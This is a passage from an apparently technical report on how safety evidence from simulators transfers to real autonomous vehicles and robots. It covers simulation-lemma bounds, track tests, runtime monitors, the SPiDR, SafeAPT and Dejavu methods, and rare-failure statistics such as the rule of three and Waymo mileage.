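Here ε₀ measures how much the starting states differ between the simulator and the world. ε_T measures how much the next state differs, averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the simulator. Both use total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event and ranges from 0 to 1. The δ in the comparison of tarmac and gravel is defined the same way.

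With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, identical starting states and a transition error of 1 per cent, the bound on the difference between expected cost in the simulator and in the world is 100 × (0.99 × 0.01/0.01), or 99. The largest possible total discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The bound therefore allows a policy with an expected cost of 0.5 in the simulator to have an expected cost of 99.5 in the world.

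The bound is so large because it adds up errors over time. It allows the two distributions to differ by 1 per cent after one step, 2 per cent after two, and another 1 per cent with each further step, and it assumes the worst possible outcome wherever they differ. By step 150 it allows a difference of 150 per cent, although two probability distributions can differ by at most 100 per cent.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. If the transition error is at most 1 per cent in every state, each step preserves at least 99 per cent of the overlap, so at least 0.99ᵗ remains after t steps. In the same example, their bound is 49.7.

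They also prove that no smaller bound is possible from the same information. For example, suppose a simulated machine stays in a harmless state forever, while the real one has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving to a state that costs 1 per step from then on. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 49.7. The transition error would have to be about one in 10,000 to bring the bound down to 1 per cent of the maximum.

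Longer horizons weaken both bounds. At ten decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives most weight to roughly the next 10 seconds. A horizon of about 17 minutes requires a factor of 0.9999. With that factor and a 1 per cent transition error, the standard bound is almost 100 times the largest possible cost, and Lobel and Parr's bound is 99 per cent of that cost.

Total variation can also treat a tiny physical difference as the largest possible error. If the simulator predicts a speed of exactly 19.40 m/s and the real car always reaches exactly 19.41 m/s, the two distributions never overlap and the error is 1, although the difference is harmless. Many real controllers also correct small deviations before they grow, which the bound does not account for. Tangri and Calliess use the bound to analyse how much real data their deployment test needs. Their safety guarantee does not depend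 on it, and the actual gap between simulation and reality has to be measured.

### The track tests of 2020

Fremont and colleagues made one of the early attempts to measure how far safety in simulation predicts safety in the world with a full-size car. They built a detailed copy of a California test track in the LGSVL driving simulator and ran Baidu's Apollo software on both the copy and the real track. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

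The team simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, of which about 2 per cent were unsafe. They chose seven for the track: two that had failed in simulation (F), three that had passed but were close to failures (M), and two that had passed comfortably (S). A pulley system moved a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
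|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were run eight times on the track, and five of those runs (62.5 per cent) were unsafe, including one collision with the dummy. Cases that were safe in simulation were run 15 times, and 14 of those runs (93.3 per cent) were safe. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 per cent and 68 to almost 100 per cent, respectively. The true uncertainty is greater because the 23 runs were repeats of only seven cases.

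The simulation was useful for finding dangerous tests, but its safe verdicts are weaker evidence than the 93.3 per cent figure suggests, because so many more cases passed than failed. If the track results applied to all 1,294 cases, 6.7 per cent of the 98 per cent that passed would be unsafe in reality, compared with 62.5 per cent of the 2 per cent that failed. The simulator would then have passed more than four-fifths of the cases that were unsafe in reality. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since the team deliberately chose three of its five safe cases near the failures.

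The simulated distance was also an unreliable safety margin. Case M3 had the second-largest distance in simulation, but one of its track runs nearly ended in a collision. On that run, Apollo's planner probably alternated between giving way and going ahead.

Some of the mismatch arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated the actual timings from four track runs, five times each. The largest deviations between the real and simulated paths were still 5 to 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds. They concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed from one another. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

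### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matched tests of two driving systems on a small-scale car and its simulated twin. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into commands. The other was modular, with a laser-based sensor to detect obstacles and separate software to plan a path. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

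| Driving system | Course | Failures in simulation | Failures in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | Hard | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | New room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular | Hard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular | New room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In total, 5 of 29 runs failed in simulation and 7 of 29 failed in the world. The totals are close only because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. For the same camera network, the simulator overestimated failures on one course and underestimated them on another, so no fixed correction factor could have made its results accurate.

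The team traced the modular system's four real-world failures on the hard course to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in all eight runs, both in the simulator and in the real world. The simulated sensor had been unrealistically good, so a monitor that relied on the same obstacle detector could have passed every simulated test and then missed the obstacles that the real car hit.

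Given identical commands, the simulated car also travelled 30.3 per cent farther than the real one, and its left turns were 45.3 per cent tighter. Its braking distance was 12.2 per cent shorter on average, but the measurements varied by more than that, and the simulated car was moving more slowly, which would itself shorten the distance. A full-size car whose braking distance was underestimated by the same proportion would hit the obstacle in the earlier example at 7 m/s. Yet once the planner knew where the obstacles were, the simulated and real paths agreed closely, presumably because the controller kept correcting the car's course. The size of a physical error is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety, which depends on whether the machine has time to correct it.

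The tests used a toy-sized car on simple indoor tracks and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic. The camera network was also trained on real images, so the simulated images differed from its training data. An agent trained in simulation would have this problem with real images instead. The team expects similar discrepancies, of different sizes, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

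In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) added small patches of noise to the camera images of a wheeled robot steered by a neural network. They searched for patches that changed its steering, tried them in simulation, and then repeated a selection on the physical robot. Of the patches that caused a failure in simulation, 95 per cent also caused one on the physical robot, but the simulation predicted only 67 per cent of the physical failures.

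A third of the real failures in this selection came from patches that had looked harmless in the simulator. That share depends on which patches the team selected, and deliberately placed noise is not a typical road hazard. The missed failures still matter for an operating envelope, because it relies on passes in the simulator and not on failures. Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is useful for finding and ranking failures but that physical tests remain necessary.

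The J-turn experiment also shows that a simulator can be accurate for some quantities and inaccurate for others in the same manoeuvre. Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared the simulator with a real car and found that the change in heading, the sideways slip angle and the rate of turn relative to speed matched, but the measures of force and roll did not. A monitor that limits slip could therefore use thresholds from this simulator with some confidence, but one meant to prevent rollover could not.

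### A spacecraft monitor on quadrotors

None of these measurements included a separate runtime monitor. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) tested learned controllers together with one, on the task of flying a small spacecraft around another to inspect it. The controllers were neural networks trained in simulation, and the monitor was a filter that limited speed and was meant to keep the centres of the two craft at least 10 metres apart. In the laboratory, a quadrotor stood in for the inspecting spacecraft, and 1 metre in space corresponded to about 1.5 centimetres in the room.

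To test the filter, the team replaced the network with a controller that steered straight at the target. At first the filter received only the simulated spacecraft's position, while the quadrotor tried to follow the simulated path. The simulated spacecraft stayed 10 metres away from the target. The quadrotor strayed inside the boundary, and the filter did not correct it because it had no information about the quadrotor.

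The team then gave the filter the quadrotor's measured position. This time both the simulated and measured positions crossed the boundary, but they settled close to 10 metres, so the filter still prevented the controller from driving the craft all the way to the target. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a version of the filter that allows for disturbances.

A network that had learned to orbit the target also behaved differently when it was given measured positions. Its thrust commands fluctuated rapidly as it reacted to noise, and its path drifted towards the laboratory wall. Both with and without the spacecraft filter, a second filter, which the laboratory had based on a model of the quadrotor's own dynamics, had to prevent a collision. This was not a failure of the spacecraft filter, because the wall lay well within the 1,000 metres that it allowed, and a different scale would have kept the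 path clear of the wall.

Dunlap and colleagues describe the controller and filter as robust to real disturbances and expect that minor improvements would assure safety in all scenarios. That seems too optimistic, because the quadrotor crossed the safety boundary even when the filter had its measured position. The X-62A's load factor overshot its limit for a similar reason, since the model left out part of the real aircraft. A quadrotor is also a poor stand-in for a spacecraft in some respects, so the tests do not measure the gap between simulation and orbit.

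### What UN and EU rules require of simulators

Regulators accept simulation as safety evidence if the manufacturer also supplies evidence about the simulator. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, allows simulation particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or in traffic. The manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

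The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is more detailed. It bases a simulator's credibility on its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers have to validate the simulation against real data, identify the parameters that most affect its results, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. In the braking example, the manufacturer would compare simulated and measured stops on every type of surface in the car's operational design domain, then move the trigger boundary outwards to cover the remaining error.

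Both regulations tie a simulator's validity to a particular use. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* also think fidelity depends on purpose, and the small-car results support this view. In the new room, the same simulator predicted that both the modular system and the camera network would succeed, but only the modular system did.

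## Keeping an agent safe when it moves from simulator to world

Engineers can improve a simulator but cannot make it match the real world exactly, so they need a way to decide when a policy trained in it may control a real machine. They can make the policy or its envelope more cautious in advance, which works if they have judged the simulator's errors correctly. Or they can require evidence from the real machine first, but gathering it takes time and carries some risk.

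### Wider margins and varied simulators

The simplest precaution is a wider margin. For the car at 20 m/s, the designer could use the 55-metre trigger boundary that suits brakes of 4 m/s², even though the simulated brakes deliver 6. This protects the car as long as the real brakes deliver at least 4 m/s². At 3.5 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at 7 m/s. A margin calculated only for weak brakes may be too small if the sensor also overestimates the gap.

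A designer can build a similar margin into training by setting a stricter limit on harm in the simulator than in the world. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. Stricter simulated limits reduced harm on the real car, but not enough to meet the real limit. With the simulated limit set to zero, training found no policy that met it. *SPiDR* adds that a uniform margin makes a policy cautious everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate.

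Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, with different values for properties such as friction, mass or motor strength. Engineers hope that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with the real machine. Roboticists use the method widely because it is simple and needs no real data, but it usually controls only the average result. Suppose engineers train a car in ten versions of the simulator and require an average crash rate of at most 1 per cent. A policy that crashes on 10 per cent of drives in the version with the weakest brakes, and never in the other nine, meets this requirement. If the real car has brakes like those, it will crash on 10 per cent of its drives.

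A small example from As and colleagues proves that the method can fail even when every simulator is close to reality. A policy can choose between two actions. In every simulator, the first earns more reward but leads to a harmful state with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the second. The safety limit on this probability is 0.6, so training selects the first action. In the world, both probabilities are 0.1 higher, so only the second action meets the limit. The proof also works for errors much smaller than 0.1.

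Varying the simulator more widely does not necessarily help. In a simulated version of the race-car task, the team widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still broke the safety limit in the test simulator. The test simulator included tyre forces that the training simulator left out, and varying the throttle setting cannot reproduce a sliding tyre. Very wide variation can also make training unstable, according to *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), while methods that train for the worst case tend to produce overly cautious policies.

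Curcio and colleagues used domain randomisation to train the four conventional policies in their comparison. Even in the smaller of the two quadrotor regions, these policies failed in 5 to 48 per cent of simulated scenarios.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

SPiDR keeps the varied simulators but also uses the differences between them as a warning. During training, it runs each action from the same state in several simulators and compares the next states they predict. It then replaces the ordinary cost c(s, a), which measures harm in state s under action a, with

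c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a).

SPiDR calculates v by adding up the variances of the predictions for each state variable. The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The policy must keep its expected total penalised cost below the safety limit, so it learns to avoid states and actions where the simulators disagree.

For example, suppose three simulators model a car with maximum braking decelerations of 5, 6 and 7 m/s². After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, they predict speeds of 17.5, 17 and 16.5 m/s, which have a variance of 0.17. Half braking gives 18.75, 18.5 and 18.25 m/s, with a variance of 0.04. The car takes twice as long to stop with half braking, but the variance at each step is only a quarter as large, so the total penalty for variance in speed is about half. Training with this penalty therefore favours braking earlier and more gently, which leaves some braking power in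 reserve.

The safety guarantee starts from an upper limit on the real cost. The expected cost in the world is at most the average cost in the simulators plus

γL/(1 − γ) × D.

D is the average Wasserstein distance between the next states that the simulators predict and the real ones. Unlike total variation, this distance accounts for the size of an error. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states, and γ is the discount factor. If the penalty is always at least as large as the added term for the least accurate simulator, any policy that meets the limit in training also meets it in the world.

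Calculating D or L requires data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, D is at most a multiple of v plus some correction terms. One of these terms represents a mismatch that remains however many simulators the designer adds. The proof also assumes that the real machine behaves much like the average simulator and that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. If every simulator had the car braking at exactly 6 m/s² and the real car braked at 4 m/s², the simulators would agree about braking and the penalty would not reflect the error.

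The team tested SPiDR in five trials on the real race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. On the Go1, it counted against the safety limit whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs might strike each other. SPiDR met the safety limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. SPiDR's caution did not hurt performance on the race car, because its slower policy avoided the overshooting that was common with domain randomisation.

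On the Go1, SPiDR also completed every trial without falling, while a competing method called RAMU followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials. This comparison probably overstates SPiDR's advantage, because RAMU had trained in a single simulator with its default settings.

The SPiDR paper describes the transfer as "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no real data, but As and colleagues chose λ partly by testing on the real machines. They start with a large λ and lower it until the real cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which the designer has to judge from experience with the simulator. SPiDR therefore still depends on the designer's judgement of how wrong the simulator might be, although it places caution more usefully than a uniform margin does.

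### Statistical verification and laboratory stages

Engineers can also test the finished policy statistically before they deploy it. Curcio and colleagues require a certificate that, with 99 per cent confidence, the policy fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios drawn in the simulator. They leave closer links between this certificate and real-world guarantees to future work, but they also ran their policies on real machines.

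One experiment compared three controllers: a neural network that had passed the statistical test, a second network that had passed it after training with random errors in its observations and commands, and the simple linear controller from which the method starts. When a real cart with a pole started 28 centimetres from the target, the network trained with errors settled it in 1.7 seconds. The other network took 18.8 seconds and the linear controller 19.3.

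The team tried the three quadrotor controllers in a second, more detailed simulator before flying them in an indoor cage. All three performed about equally well in that simulator, but in the cage, with a powerful fan blowing, the linear controller failed while both networks completed the course.

The team also tested two networks from the first stage of training in the second simulator. Both had passed the statistical test over the original, smaller region, but neither could complete the course, although the linear controller, designed for the same small region, could. A certificate from one simulator may therefore not hold even in another simulator.

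Curcio and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a large verified region to transfer, and that the region's size indicates whether the policy is ready. Their evidence is suggestive, but the networks with larger regions had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, which may explain their success just as well.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, a 2023 method by Hsu and colleagues, includes such an intermediate stage in training. According to Tangri and Calliess, the method places a high-fidelity environment between the simulator and the world and adds a learned shield. The intermediate stage is further training in a more accurate simulator, according to As and colleagues, who designed SPiDR partly to avoid the computation this requires.

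An intermediate stage between simulation and deployment helps only with the dangers it contains. Testing a controller in a cage with a fan can show that it copes badly with wind, but not how it responds to rain or a bird. Similarly, a shield learned in the laboratory helps only with dangers that were present there.

### Choosing a policy through cautious trials

Some machines can try new policies in the world as long as each attempt is unlikely to do harm. In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) first produce many policies in simulation, each suited to a different goal. They run every policy under several simulated conditions and record its worst safety score. For a robot arm that hits an ice-hockey puck across a table, the score is the puck's smallest distance from the edge, which must be at least 10 centimetres.

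The real table's friction is unknown, so these scores may be wrong. SafeAPT uses them as a starting estimate and corrects them after each real hit with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ for every policy. It tries a policy only if

μ − κσ ≥ the safety limit,

where κ sets how cautious the robot is. Among the policies that qualify, it picks the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward.

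Suppose κ is 2 and the model predicts that a policy will keep the puck 16 centimetres from the edge, with a standard deviation of 4. The cautious estimate is 8 centimetres, so the robot does not try this policy. If hits with similar policies reduce the standard deviation to 2 centimetres, the estimate rises to 12 and the policy qualifies. If the model is accurate, a policy that only just qualifies has a 2.3 per cent chance of breaking the limit.

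In eight series of up to 15 hits on a real robot arm, SafeAPT never broke the safety limit. A version that used the simulated safety scores without real-world corrections broke it an average of 4.4 times per series. Another version corrected the scores but had built its collection in simulations with only one friction value, and it broke the limit an average of 3.0 times per series.

In simulation, SafeAPT occasionally broke the limit. An arm that had to avoid four forbidden areas broke it 0.33 times per 20 attempts on average. This matters little when a puck slides too close to the edge of a table, but for a car, each failed trial could be a crash. The first trial depends on the simulated scores because there are no real ones yet.

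### Estimating a new policy's cost from an old one's data

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, lets a candidate policy act only after approving it. A trusted policy, which they call the baseline, controls the real machine and collects data. Engineers train the candidate in the simulator and freeze it. Dejavu then uses the baseline's data to estimate how much harm the candidate would have caused in the same world.

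This is possible because the two policies often choose the same actions, but with different frequencies. Suppose a car meets slow traffic once per drive and can either brake or hold its speed. A drive gets a penalty of 1 if the car then comes too close to another vehicle, and 0 otherwise. The baseline drives 100 times.

| Action | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Drives | Drives with a cost |
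|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 80 | 4 |
| Hold speed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

The weight is the candidate's probability divided by the baseline's. The baseline's average cost is 9/100, or 0.09. The candidate's estimated cost is (4 × 0.75 + 5 × 2)/100, or 0.13, because it would hold its speed, the more dangerous choice, twice as often. Neither calculation uses the simulator. If the limit were 0.1, the baseline would meet it but the candidate probably would not.

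The weights multiply over several decisions. Holding speed at two such decisions gives a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, and at ten gives 1,024, so one unusual drive could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the combined weight, at about 2.72 in the experiments. It also trains the candidate to stay close to the baseline, which keeps the weights near 1.

The baseline must at least occasionally choose each action that the candidate might choose. If it always braked for slow traffic, its data would contain no information about holding speed, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. A trusted policy that never varies its behaviour is therefore a poor source of data, even if it is safe.

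### A bound that holds whenever the engineers check

With 100 drives, an estimate of 0.13 could easily be wrong, so Dejavu calculates an upper bound on the candidate's true cost and approves the candidate only if the bound is below the limit. Engineers will want to check the bound repeatedly as data arrives and stop once it is low enough. This would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, because each check gives a lucky run of data another chance to mislead them, so Dejavu needs a bound that is valid at every sample size at once.

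It gets one from a kind of betting. The test rescales each reweighted cost to a number Y between 0 and 1, and the safety limit to a number m on the same scale. It starts with a capital of 1 and, after each episode, multiplies this capital by

1 + b(m − Y),

where b is the size of the bet, fixed before the episode's result is known. Episodes with costs below the limit increase the capital, and those with costs above it reduce it. If the candidate's true average is at or above the limit, the capital has no tendency to grow. A theorem that Ville published in 1939 then says that the probability of its ever reaching 1/α is at most α. Dejavu approves the candidate when the capital reaches that level.

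With α at 0.05, the capital has to reach 20. If m is 0.2 and b is always 0.5, each zero-cost episode multiplies the capital by 1.1, so 32 in a row are enough. An episode with the maximum cost multiplies it by 0.6, which undoes the gain from about five zero-cost episodes.

Real tests need more data because the possible range of reweighted costs is much wider. In Tangri and Calliess's experiment with a running robot, the limit was less than 2 per cent of this range. Their formula implies that the first candidate would need about 430 episodes of 1,000 steps each, even if the recorded data contained no costs.

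### One error budget for every update

Engineers may update a policy many times, and a small chance of error at each update adds up. If each test had a 1 per cent chance of approving an unsafe policy, the total could reach 10 per cent after ten tests. Dejavu instead limits the total chance of error over the machine's whole life. In the experiments, this limit was 10 per cent, with 2.5 per cent for the chance that the original baseline was unsafe and 7.5 per cent for all later approvals.

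Each approved candidate becomes the new baseline, and a new round of tests begins. The first round receives half of the 0.075, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many rounds there are. Within a round, Dejavu divides the share among successive candidates. If a candidate passes, its part goes to the next round. If it fails, the next candidate can be tested on the same data, provided that nobody used the data or the test results to train or choose that next candidate.

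A 10 per cent chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy may be too high for a car, but a stricter limit does not require a prohibitive amount of data. The data needed grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing the allowed error of one test from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it.

The guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is. Candidates from a poor simulator fail the test or need a lot of data to pass it, which wastes time but does not weaken the approval. This is a major advantage over SPiDR, and over the theoretical bound on the gap between simulation and reality, which is usually too loose to approve anything.

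### Tests in simulated "real" worlds

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard problems. They made a "real" version of each and gave the training simulator deliberately optimistic settings. The last column shows the average share of the weights that remained after Dejavu applied the cap, where 1 would mean the cap had no effect.

| Task | What costs 1 per step | How the "real" version differed | Share of weight kept |
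|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Exceeding 3.21 m/s | Motors 10–30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter | 0.80 |
| Navigation | Entering a hazard zone | Motors 10–30% stronger, commands one step late | 0.92 |
| Icy lake | Stepping on an icy tile | Success setting of 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 | 0.98 |

Across 20 random seeds per method, Dejavu kept unsafe deployments within its error budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. One of those, high-confidence policy improvement, is an earlier method that also tests candidates on a baseline's data. It hardly improved on the original policy. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly in the "real" version, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

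SPiDR also stayed safe on all three tasks, but earned less reward than Dejavu. The team tuned its λ separately for each task by trying several values in the "real" version, but did not count those trials when reporting that SPiDR used no "real" data. Dejavu did not need such tuning, but it used an average of 9.57 million "real" steps on the running task, which would take 11 days of continuous operation at ten decisions a second.

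These results support the method's logic more than its readiness for real machines. The "real" versions were also simulations, with fixed settings within each run and an exact measure of cost. No sensors got dirty and no parts wore out. Twenty runs are also too few to check a 10 per cent error budget closely. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of deploying an unsafe policy, the chance of seeing none in 20 runs would be 12 per cent.

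### The assumptions behind approval

The first assumption is that the starting policy is safe. In the experiments, the team checked this by running the original policy in the "real" version, for 256 episodes on two of the tasks. An operator with an established controller may already have the records needed to check this, but the maker of a new kind of vehicle may have no trusted policy.

Dejavu also assumes that the combined weights never exceed the cap. When they do, the cap lowers the estimated cost and makes the candidate look safer than it is. The shares in the table show that this happened on all three tasks. If the cap had removed 20 per cent of the weight at every step for the running robot, Tangri and Calliess's formula would allow the estimate to be as much as 20 too low, against a limit of 5. That is a worst case, and the deployed policies stayed within the error budget, but strictly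 the proof does not cover these runs. An engineer can at least measure how much weight the cap removes and reject an approval that depends too heavily on the cap.

The episodes must be independent and start from the same distribution of states. A hundred drives on one wet afternoon share the same weather, so they are much less informative than a hundred spread over a year. The real dynamics also have to stay the same, so data collected in summer cannot support an approval for icy roads, and data from new brakes cannot support one for worn brakes. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously, without separate episodes, and change over time. They leave such systems to future work.

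### Why an approved policy still needs a monitor

Dejavu limits a policy's average discounted cost, whereas an operating envelope applies at every moment. The cost limit for the running robot was 5, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot broke the speed limit at every step of an episode, the cost would be about 100. A policy that did this in one episode out of 20 and stayed under the speed limit in the other 19 would average 5 and meet the cost limit.

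Discounting also hides late violations. A robot that kept to the speed limit for the first 300 steps of every episode and broke it on the remaining 700 would have a cost of only 4.9, which is within the cost limit. A designer can choose a lower cost limit or a higher discount factor, but any average cost above zero leaves room for some violations, and a statistical test cannot establish that the average is exactly zero.

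SPiDR and ordinary domain randomisation also limit an average. The certificate from Curcio and colleagues is stricter because a single violation makes a scenario a failure, but it still allows 1 per cent of scenarios to fail. None of these methods can show whether a car 40 metres from an obstacle could recover from its next action. The monitor has to check that before the car acts, using the fallback controller and the current state.

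A designer can evaluate a candidate policy and its monitor together if the monitor is running while the baseline collects data. The designer treats the monitor as part of the world and calculates the weights from the actions that each policy proposes. Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the driving agent improved, and evaluating the two together would help with this problem. The approval would apply only to that version of the monitor, so any change to it would require new data.

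## Judging rare dangers from little data

Dejavu's approval test measures harm, so it works best when harm is common enough to count. The running robot could exceed its speed limit at any step, but a good driving agent may cover millions of miles without seriously injuring anyone. Engineers then have too few failures to estimate how often the agent fails, and too few unsafe examples to train or test a monitor. They may also not know that some dangers exist. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others. For example, a simulator can supply thousands of crashes for training a monitor without showing how often they would happen on the road.

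### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent drives without a crash, and its true chance of crashing is p per drive. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability exactly 5 per cent, since any larger p would make the clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

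When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean drives, engineers can rule out a crash rate above one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 drives are too few to establish that. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why excluding a failure rate of 1 per cent took 459 clean runs in the earlier example. One crash in the n drives raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

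As with Dejavu, the drives must be independent and resemble those the agent will make in service. The agent must also stay the same, so strictly speaking, the count restarts after every update.

ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for hazards that can arise even when no component has broken, includes the same rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard's formula for the distance a car must cover without a failure: −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable failure rate and α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose failure rate is above A. With α at 0.05, the distance is about 3/A.

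The standard's example is automatic emergency braking, which must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If such collisions happened once per million kilometres, the car would have to drive 3 million kilometres without braking falsely. If it brakes falsely before then, it fails the test, and the engineers cannot simply extend it, whereas Dejavu's betting method would let them.

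### Road deaths and driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

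Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. The table gives the distances required for deaths and for two outcomes that occur more often.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
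| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the cars in Google's self-driving project had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week in March. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July but would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

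The 275-million-mile figure applies only to miles without a death, and Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, so passing that figure does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths. At the 2013 US average, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so chance would strongly affect any comparison. The national average is also a rough benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly in cities. Combining many software versions in the total gives more data but cannot show that the latest version is as safe as the average.

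The evidence is much stronger for less rare outcomes. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the 95 per cent upper bound is 7.8 crashes, or 13 per cent of the human figure. However, a fall in serious injuries does not guarantee an equal fall in deaths, because software could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

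TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Comparable evidence for other fleets is scarcer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can compare crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage. It instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but cannot show how often any type occurs.

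### Splitting a rare failure into more common parts

Engineers can sometimes shorten a test by measuring an event that is more common than the harm. In the braking example, a false activation causes a collision only if another car is close behind and its driver cannot react in time. Suppose a car is close behind in 10 per cent of cases, and 20 per cent of those drivers cannot react in time. Then 2 per cent of false activations cause a collision, so the acceptable rate of false activations is 50 times higher than the acceptable rate of collisions. The required test distance falls from 3 million kilometres to 60,000. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this calculation normally leaves out the uncertainty in the two percentages.

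The same idea seems ideal for an agent with a monitor. Suppose the agent alone would crash on one drive in 10,000, and the monitor fails to prevent one in 1,000 of those crashes. The combined system then crashes once in 10 million drives. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million clean drives. Testing the two parts separately takes about 30,000 clean drives for the agent and 3,000 prevented crashes for the monitor. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of error, so together they give at least 90 per cent confidence in the combined rate.

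An agent that would crash once in 10,000 drives has to make 30 million drives to produce 3,000 crashes for testing the monitor. Testing the monitor separately saves time only if the crashes come from another source, such as a simulator or an older agent. Betschinske and colleagues accept data from an older system only if engineers can show that it is equivalent for this purpose. This matters because in Terrosi and colleagues' driving experiments, the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the agent improved.

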